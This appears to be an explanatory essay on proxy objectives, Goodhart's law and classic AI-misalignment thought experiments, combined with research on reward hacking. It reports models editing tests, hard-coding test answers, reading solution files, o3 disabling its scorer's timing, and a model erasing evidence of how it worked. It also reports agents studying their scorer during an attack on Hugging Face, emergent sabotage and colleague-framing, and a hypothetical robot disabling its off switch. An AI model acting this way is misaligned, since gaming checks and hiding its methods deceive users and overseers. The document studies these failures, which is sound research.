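As *t* rises from 2 to 5, the robot's score and the true value to the owner both go up, so the score is a good guide to what the owner wants. Someone who watched the robot only during this period would reasonably trust the score. Beyond 5, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

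A proxy can also fail because it contains mistakes. Suppose that a program scores answers to a question, and that their true quality varies evenly from 0 to 10. The program is right about almost all of them, but one answer in a thousand has some quirk that makes it award 100, whatever the answer's quality. Somebody generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a quirky answer | Average score | Average true quality |
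|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 100.0 | 5.0 |

A moderate search helps a great deal, but a very large one almost always finds a quirk, and the answer is then no better than one picked at random. If the quirk appeared only in worthless answers, the result would be much worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes the general pattern, in which more optimisation becomes useless when very large errors are common enough compared with very good outcomes, and harmful when they are more common still.

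But a proxy doesn't have to fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the proxy stays informative however hard the system optimises it, and the true goal also reaches its maximum. Weak optimisation can help even when the proxy is poor. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls this result "Goldilocks' Law".

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

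In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked which proxies could never mislead a machine. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The tidying robot's proxy is hackable because *t* = 10 scores higher than *t* = 5 on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

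Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the designer awards points for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, this proxy is safe as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. The robot may miss a point that the owner cares about, but the proxy will never rank one plan above another that the owner prefers.

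If the designer forgets the bedroom too, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns none, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that omissions are harmless as long as the omitted things together don't matter more than any single thing the proxy includes.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. One robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and cleans nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first robot an average score of 0.5 and the second 0, but the second is worth more to the owner, at 1 compared with an average of 0.5.

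Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When a system can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it scores every policy the same and so gives the system nothing to learn from. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. If the system has a finite list of policies, their theorem says that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' patterns of behaviour don't all lie along one line.

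The result matters for the everyday-task stories. A reward for a narrow task, such as fetching coffee, is a proxy for everything people value, so it is hackable, even though a designer might hope to reward the task without having to describe those wider values.

That sounds worse than it is, because the definition is very strict. It counts policies that score badly on the proxy but are very good for people, and a machine is unlikely to find one by chance. Skalse and colleagues remark, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves people worse off than some baseline policy would. If the baseline is *t* = 2, the tidying robot starts reward hacking only after *t*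 = 8.

### A racing boat and a model of human ratings

The best-known real example comes from the racing game *CoastRunners*. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play it. Skalse and colleagues recount that the system's boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Training strengthened whatever behaviour raised the score, so the system could learn to circle without planning to cheat.

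People also game measures that affect them. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. They also cite a study of AI systems by Pan and colleagues, which tried flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

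Designers can avoid writing a reward by hand if they train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how people would rate an answer. This moves the problem to the reward model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when an AI system optimises such a model increasingly hard. The predicted rating kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell, as in the table of quirky answers.

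The "true" score in this experiment came from another reward model that stood in for human raters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimising an imperfect copy of a standard eventually leads away from that standard, but weaker evidence about when real people would have noticed the answers getting worse.

### How often do coding models cheat?

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. But since then, AI companies have trained models on large numbers of programming tasks in which a model is rewarded when its code passes automatic tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct code.

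In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating on such tasks by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. The researchers told the models to put the instructions first, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

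OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects in which the researchers had changed one expected result, but on only 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests, even though their instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

On puzzles with two contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the software projects, letting models stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

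Newer models still cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder containing the solution and the tests within reach of models working on 89 computing tasks, and recorded whether they opened the files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |
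| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The rates without a warning probably exaggerate the problem, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid the models to read them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to do the task again without it. Opening the files after a warning is harder to excuse. The models may also have cheated in other ways, since Roth and colleagues could detect only the cheating they had planned for.

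How often a model cheats depends on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on two other tests. The models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate in the table but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

Models seem to cheat more on harder tasks in most settings. Roth and colleagues found this, and so did Gui (2026) in *Coding or Cheating?*. Gui gave models 20 tasks from large software projects and removed every copy of the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some of the searches Gui counts might be ordinary troubleshooting, but the pattern recurred across tasks and models.

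Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where the answers had leaked. If so, it began as reward hacking, because searching earned reward, and it continued later, when searching could achieve nothing and there was no reward to collect.

### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a habit of cheating can also spread to behaviour unrelated to tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the study that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

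Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about some ways to cheat. In some runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end it was cheating almost all the time. These models also did worse on unrelated tests of behaviour, such as one in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that didn't learn to cheat showed no such change.

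Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also found that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour, but their results were more mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models that learned to cheat consistently. One framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but others changed little, and the same model could do badly on one test and well on the next.

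When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The tests were just as flawed and the reward was the same as when the model wasn't told this, so what it learned depended on what it was told as well as on the reward. This differs from the stories, in which the objective alone determines everything the machine does.

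This remedy isn't dependable. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. Jose and Stastny also tried first training a model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than a model that hadn't seen the documents.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to get the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

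A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents had already found another way to produce the required result, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents were trying to satisfy a rule they had inferred from a description of the test.

This reward hacking differs from the boat's. The boat learned to circle by trial and error, while the agents reasoned about the measure itself and tried to find out what it would count. They also knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks, which bears on whether a clever machine would understand what people meant.

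However, the agents didn't simply maximise their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help each other. Some of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a good score, so they had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help.

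METR relied heavily on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the enormous record of what the agents did. It also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. A later Anthropic experiment suggests one possible cause. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model was willing to attack outside organisations to get a better score, which the version they started from never did.

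The trained model seemed well behaved whenever there was no clear grader to satisfy. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. It would do serious harm for a score, as the machines in the stories would, but it didn't appear to have a long-term plan. The experiment shows that training with many loopholes can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI.

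### Matching the stories to the failures

The technical terms name different parts of what can go wrong, so several may apply to one case. For example, reward hacking exploits a misspecified objective, and if cheating is rewarded during training, the model may wrongly learn to pursue good grades as a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to detect this goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, since a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

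In the longer passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces, Russell lists harmful subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, separately from the problem of getting the objective right. The distinction is useful, but an objective that included everything the owner wanted would also account for the harm these subgoals cause.

| Story | Closest technical failure | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
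| Robot and vase | Misspecified objective | The vase is simply in the way, whereas in the theorem the omitted attribute competes for a limited resource |
| Broom and cauldron | Misspecified objective | The score does omit the flood, but the broom keeps pouring because it can never be certain that the cauldron is full |
| King Midas | Misspecified objective | Nothing is searching for the best way to make gold, and the first touch of food is enough to cause the harm |
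| Paperclip maximiser, 2003 paper | Misspecified objective, leading to harmful subgoals | A proxy is a stand-in for something people want, but nobody in this version wanted paperclips |
| "Squiggle" version of the paperclip maximiser | Wrongly learned goal | The story gives no account of how training would produce such a strange goal |
| Riemann hypothesis machine | Harmful subgoal: gaining resources | The objective also leaves out the people who wanted the proof |
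| Coffee robot | Harmful subgoal: avoiding shutdown | The objective also leaves out the owner's wish to be able to switch it off |
| Robot that cooks the cat | Misspecified objective or wrongly learned goal | Russell doesn't say whether the training was faulty or the robot learned the wrong lesson from good training |
| Wiener's war-game machine | Reward hacking | The machine wins by the rules it was given, without needing a loophole or a trick |
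| The monkey's paw | Reward hacking | The money arrives by a route the man would have refused, but the paw's maker intended wishes to go wrong |

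## Would a clever machine not know what we meant?

Many people who first hear about the paperclip maximiser object that any machine clever enough to take over the world would also know that nobody wanted it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *Enlightenment Now*, and Popular Science published an adapted extract as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). Pinker lists several scenarios, including a machine that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam, and one that maximises happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls them "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

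Pinker argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. He says that only in a television comedy would a robot told to "Grab the waiter" lift the head waiter into the air.

The objection is strongest when we write out its steps:

1. To overcome human resistance, a machine must be good at predicting what people will say and do.
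2. It can't predict people well without understanding what they mean.
3. So a machine that could overcome human resistance would understand what its makers meant by the goal they gave it.
4. A machine that understands what its makers meant will do what they meant.
5. So a badly worded goal could not lead such a machine to destroy its makers.

A machine might conceivably take over with one narrow trick and little understanding of people. But in most of the stories the machine can outplan everybody. Steps 1 to 3 are reasonable for such a machine, and the dispute is about step 4.

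Pinker himself gives a reason to doubt it when he argues, earlier in the same essay, that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a clever machine needn't want to do what its makers meant either. His remark about testing is a separate objection, similar to LeCun's about cars without brakes. It would apply even to a machine that fully understood its instructions.

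### Do good values come with intelligence?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, does defend something like step 4. She discusses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that has to restore carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks this machine is impossible. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she expects the same of any machine with general intelligence. Its goals would develop with the rest of its mind, in human society, rather than being "inserted", and its common sense, values and social judgement would keep them in check.

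Mitchell admits that she can't prove this. She also expected generally intelligent AI to take many decades, if not centuries, which now looks much too slow. But language models support part of her argument, because they learn about human values from the same text that makes them capable. They may not act on those values, though, and experiments can help to show whether they do.

Mitchell and Russell debated the subject in 2021. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about the event, suggests that they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and sensible. In Mitchell's sense, a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent. But it would be just as able to turn matter into paperclips if we didn't call it intelligent. The post compares the machine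 to a company that pursues a narrow goal very effectively, which we might call powerful but not intelligent.

A commenter on the post found a gap in Mitchell's reasoning. A capable AI may well be able to distinguish what people say from what they mean, but it doesn't follow that the AI will review its own goals and correct them to match what people meant. People often discover that their parents wanted them to want something else, and don't change what they want as a result.

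### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up the standard reply in 2013 with the phrase "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A machine can understand exactly what its makers meant, but this will change its behaviour only if its goal gives some weight to their intentions.

A research agenda from MIRI, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), illustrates this with humans. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this don't suddenly decide that contraception is abhorrent. The comparison is loose, since natural selection has no real intentions, but it shows that a mind can understand where its goals came from without changing them.

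In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make people smile. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, explains that most of us picture the machine telling jokes because our habits of thought filter out nastier methods. But the machine could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", which *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary, defines as doing what people ask in an unforeseen and destructive way.

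Suppose the machine's score is the number of minutes per day that the average person spends smiling. Jokes score 30, and paralysis scores 1,440. The programmers find out about the paralysis plan and protest. The machine had thought they might approve and now knows they don't, but paralysis still scores 1,440. If the score had instead depended on whether people smile for reasons the programmers would approve of, the protest would be evidence that paralysis scores badly, and the machine would drop the plan.

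Bostrom had already answered Pinker's charge of misunderstanding in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He grants that the AI may well know that its programmers meant something else. But its goal is the one they wrote, so it would use its knowledge of what they meant only to pursue that goal.

An obvious remedy is to tell the machine to do what people mean. Bensinger replies, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that somebody has to write that instruction into the machine before it is clever enough to interpret it. The finished superintelligence would know what the instruction should have been, but by then it would be acting on the version its programmers managed to write. This reply assumes that machines won't understand ordinary language until it is too late for programmers to use that ability, an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

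### Loosemore's contradiction

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that the reply is incoherent. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, because its knowledge is incomplete, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short. If its makers tell it that the dopamine drip is the result of a design error and it answers "I don't care", it is treating its own conclusions as beyond question, although it knows they aren't. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that any machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

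*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply, points out that the machine in the story doesn't claim to be infallible. It updates its beliefs to accept that the programmers consider its goal a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

The reply is right, because a machine can be wrong in two ways. It can be wrong about whether the drip produces the most happiness by the machine's own measure, and a machine that knows it is fallible should check this carefully. The measure itself can also be wrong by the programmers' standards, but doubting its own reasoning gives the machine no reason to adopt those standards.

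Loosemore is more persuasive about safety checks. He suggests a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire anybody's brain without first checking whether it was allowed to.

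The answer depends on how the check works. If approval adds to the machine's score, rewiring the programmers is an effective way to raise it. If the machine can't take any action without approval, it also needs approval to rewire the programmers, and they will refuse. Such a rule avoids Yudkowsky's objection, but somebody still has to define "action" and "approval" and make sure the machine can't get around the rule.

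Loosemore also argues that the stories assume an outdated design, in which a logical engine works out the consequences of one explicit goal. Nobody had made such a machine work at a human level. He noted that about seven billion people already had minds of another kind, which weigh many weak considerations at once. Today's language models resemble the second design more than the first, which raises the question of whether they also behave more sensibly.

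### The Outcome Pump

In Yudkowsky's best-known wish story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the device that grants the wish has no mind. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time unless the outcome you specified occurs. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners. You show it a photograph of your mother and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

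The pump changes the odds of each outcome according to how likely it is to let that outcome stand. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin normally has equal chances of heads and tails. If the pump resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. The same calculation applies to the fire, here with invented figures:

| What happens to your mother | Chance without the pump | Chance that the pump lets it stand | Chance with the pump |
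|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| A firefighter carries her 30 metres away | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres away | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 90.2% |

Without the pump, the rescue is 100 times as likely as the explosion, but the pump makes the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue, because the explosion moves her further.

You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. Even if you excluded every way of dying, you would still care whether she was burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog got out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

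The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to prevent outcomes you would regret. The pump almost always resets any future in which somebody presses the button. In the story, a burning beam flattens you as you reach for the button, so you never press it and that future isn't reset. The coffee robot disables its off switch for a similar reason, but unlike the pump, it has to plan to do so.

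The Outcome Pump isn't clever, so nobody can object that it is too clever to misunderstand the wish. The wish goes wrong because it uses distance as a stand-in for safety. Since the Pump doesn't understand people, we can't learn from the story what a machine that did understand them would do.

### Tiny smiling faces

In another story about smiles, the machine learns the measure itself. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that learns to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then tries to increase it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a program trained on photographs of smiling people also counted a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, since a powerful enough machine might then fill the galaxy with such pictures.

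According to Loosemore, Hibbard gave an early version of Pinker's objection. Hibbard argued that the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two pictures apart is easy, since a program only has to compare the pixels. Deciding whether a new picture counts as a smile is much harder, because it depends on what the program learned from its examples, and none of them was a microscopic smiley. The part of the machine that makes plans might correctly distinguish a smiley from a happy person. But the part that awards the score still gives the smiley a high score, and the machine chooses its plans to maximise that score.

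Hibbard could fairly reply that a better program would reject the smileys, and today's programs probably would. But Yudkowsky also argued that a machine with a perfect smile detector would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could make. Better recognition would let the machine identify smiles more accurately, but smiles would still be a poor measure of happiness.

The understanding objection therefore works against some stories and not others:

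| Story | Must the machine misunderstand people? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot told to "grab the waiter" | Yes | It takes an ordinary phrase literally |
| Factory AI asked in English for as many paperclips as possible | Yes, if its goal is to do what people mean | It thinks the request has no limits |
| Russell's climate machine | Only if its goal is to do what people mean | It meets the carbon dioxide target and ignores everything else |
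| Outcome Pump | No, it understands nothing | Distance is a poor stand-in for safety |
| Bostrom's smile machine | No | Its score counts smiles and ignores their cause |
| Tiny smiling faces | No, but its learned test for smiles is wrong | The score accepts things that aren't people |
| Coffee robot | No | Its score gives no weight to the owner's wish to switch it off |
| "Squiggle" maximiser | No | Training produces a goal that nobody chose |

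Some of the confusion comes from how the thought experiments are told. Russell, for example, asks what happens if the climate machine "believes" that removing people is the solution, which makes it sound as if the machine has misunderstood what people wanted.

### What did the early stories predict?

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to questions such as whether blowing up a burning building was a good way to rescue somebody, and it usually did what its users intended. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to expect AI to struggle with common sense. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that they had never expected this, and that the difficulty was in getting a system to care about what people meant.

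Barnett made a narrower claim than many of his critics realised. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he saw *specifying* values as a separate problem from either understanding them or caring about them. To specify them, people need a function they can consult that reliably separates good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that understands values but stays silent or lies doesn't provide one. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came very close to providing one, at about the level of an ordinary person, and that MIRI had described specifying values as hard.

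The early texts support parts of both accounts:

| Text | What it says about understanding, specifying and caring |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | A safe wish has to include everything we value, and the list is enormous |
| Bensinger, 2013 | A superintelligence will understand our values, but it will act on the imperfect goal its programmers wrote |
| Soares, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" |
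| Soares, 2017 | The critical work is mostly in having the machine learn the right values and in connecting them properly to its choices |
| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions is implausible, and a machine that can work them out must also be built to pursue them |

MIRI's researchers were right that they hadn't predicted that a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand a request. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the Outcome Pump essay, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He explained that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which affects how hard it is to make an AI want the right things. He also pointed out that the essay's central example isn't an AI.

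This defence is accurate about the pump, but one reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible that the essay isn't a parable about AI. The essay does discuss genies of different levels of intelligence, and its readers were interested in AI.

However, getting a machine to care about what we meant wasn't the only difficulty. Soares and MIRI's agenda also treated specifying values as a serious, separate problem. MIRI's researchers also expected machines to understand language much later than they did. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised somebody's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 arriving so early. Because machines learned English years before the brink of superintelligence, people can use their understanding to help specify values.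 Nobody could have done this if machines had learned English only at the brink.

How much this helps depends on how hard a machine optimises the model's judgements. Suppose we replace the pump's distance setting with a language model that labels each outcome "good" or "bad". It rejects the explosion, which is a great improvement. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million outcome in which your mother dies but the scene looks like a perfect rescue, and the model labels it "good". The real rescue has a 10% chance, so if the pump keeps any outcome labelled "good", the real rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as the false one. But if the model gives scores instead, and the false rescue scores so highly that the pump is a million times more likely to keep it than the real one, the false rescue becomes ten times as likely as the real one.

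Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand that a machine have better judgement than a human. He notes that, according to the 2007 essay, the judgements we need are in our own brains. He is right about the essay, but the false rescue might fool a person too.

About a year later, Barnett wrote that his wording had been careless and restated his main point. He said that around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected it to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is a fair criticism of the broom and the English-speaking paperclip factory as predictions about chatbots. It has less force against the claim that a more powerful system might not care what we meant. Three of the people Barnett had criticised still make that claim, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that superintelligent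 AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals".

### Models that know they are cheating

Researchers can test step 4 with language models by asking a model what the user wanted and comparing its answer with what it did. The boat in *CoastRunners* couldn't have known it was supposed to finish the race. By contrast, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that understood a task and cheated anyway.

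In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for calculating running totals. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer time it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR also tried making the intention clearer on another task. Telling o3 to solve the problem the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR admits that the model could probably tell this scenario was artificial. Models might also treat such tests as a game in which loopholes are part of the challenge.

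The ten answers of "no" show that o3 could recognise a violation when asked about it, but not that it had the user's wishes in mind while writing the program. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its cheating *was* what the user wanted.

Later evidence is also mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models during hacking tests in which they had to find hidden codes in simulated computer systems and follow rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. When researchers asked the models about these attempts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Many models didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. In other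 cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

"The genie knows, but doesn't care" describes only the last of these. A model that sincerely thinks it has permission has misread its instructions, a mistake Pinker said no clever machine would make. A model that never considers the question may have the relevant knowledge but not use it, as people do when they drive straight home on a day they meant to stop at the shops.

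If understanding led reliably to good behaviour, the more capable models should have cheated less. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that more capable models generally cheated more in Zhong and colleagues' tests with contradictory instructions. These comparisons can't separate the effects of capability from those of training, but they don't support step 4.

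A model that hides what it did gives better evidence that it knew what people wanted than one that answers a question about it later. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. This is hard to explain unless the model expected somebody to object, although the METR researchers who studied the case didn't think it was a reason for alarm yet.

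Still, "doesn't care" is too strong for most of these systems. When Roth and colleagues explicitly banned opening the solution files, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped opening them entirely. A system that gave people's wishes no weight wouldn't have changed its behaviour unless it expected to be caught. The models act as though they give some weight to what people want, but in some settings give more to getting a good score.

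### A badly thought-out prompt

The AI researcher Toby Walsh returned to King Midas in his 2026 book *God AI*. An excerpt published on 5 December, Walsh and Osborne's *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026), traces the danger to "a poorly thought out prompt" fed into an advanced AI. A prompt is a user's written request to a language model. Walsh is writing about future systems as well as today's chatbots. He expects AI to become smarter than humans, probably within this lifetime, according to a review in The Point (2026).

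This version is easier to picture than a programmer writing a utility function, because millions of people write careless prompts every day. But it is also the version most open to Pinker's objection. A prompt isn't the machine's objective, and training has shaped how the model responds to requests before anybody types one. A model that reliably does what people mean will usually do no harm when given a careless prompt. Even careful wording may not help much if the model can work out what people mean but that doesn't guide what it does, as METR found when it told o3 not to cheat.

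Prompts matter most when the machine can't tell what the user wants. In the office task with two emails from Alice, for example, if nothing on the computer indicated which one the user meant, even the most intelligent model would have to ask.

Midas had a different problem. Bacchus understood his wish, and Midas really did want everything he touched to turn to gold, but he hadn't considered that this would include his food. A machine that did what Midas meant when he spoke would have ruined him, while one that did what he would want on reflection would have warned him first. "Doing what we mean" can refer to either, but only the second kind of machine protects us from a badly thought-out instruction.

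Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warns that AI systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", rather than human well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He thinks an AI might work out subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people, even if nobody using it means any harm. This could happen even with a carefully considered prompt, because the harm would come from the steps the machine chose for itself.

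## Do AI systems pursue one goal the way the machines in the stories do?

The paperclip maximiser has one goal from the start, and everything it does serves that goal. The coding models in the last two sections look less single-minded, since the same model may cheat on one test and behave well on the next. But theorists had reasons to expect that a very capable AI would pursue a fixed goal consistently, and the oldest of those reasons applies however the AI is built.

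### The argument from consistency

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea, and coffee to juice, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. If it starts with coffee, it will pay a penny for tea, another for juice and a third to get the coffee back. It then has the same drink and three pence less, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that ranked the drinks in a fixed order would swap at most twice and then stop.

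In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences, then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky and others applied this kind of argument to AI. They argued that a superintelligent machine wouldn't leave itself open to a trick that humans could spot, so it should look to us as if it maximises expected utility.

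Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't show that the machine would pursue goals in the world. He could have been describing a robot that only twitches. Suppose a utility function awards 1 point whenever the robot does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the highest possible score at every step, so it perfectly maximises expected utility. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades either, because it doesn't trade. A utility function like this exists for any behaviour, so knowing only that a machine maximises *some* utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

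The twitching robot's utility function scores its own actions, while the paperclip maximiser's scores the state of the world. The argument from consistency to danger therefore needs a further premise, that the machine's utility function scores outcomes in the world. Shah thought people probably would build machines like that, because they want machines that get things done, but this is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the theorem. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades and choose very consistently between positions on the board. But they consider only chess moves, unlike Minsky's imaginary chess player, which tried to turn the universe into computers.

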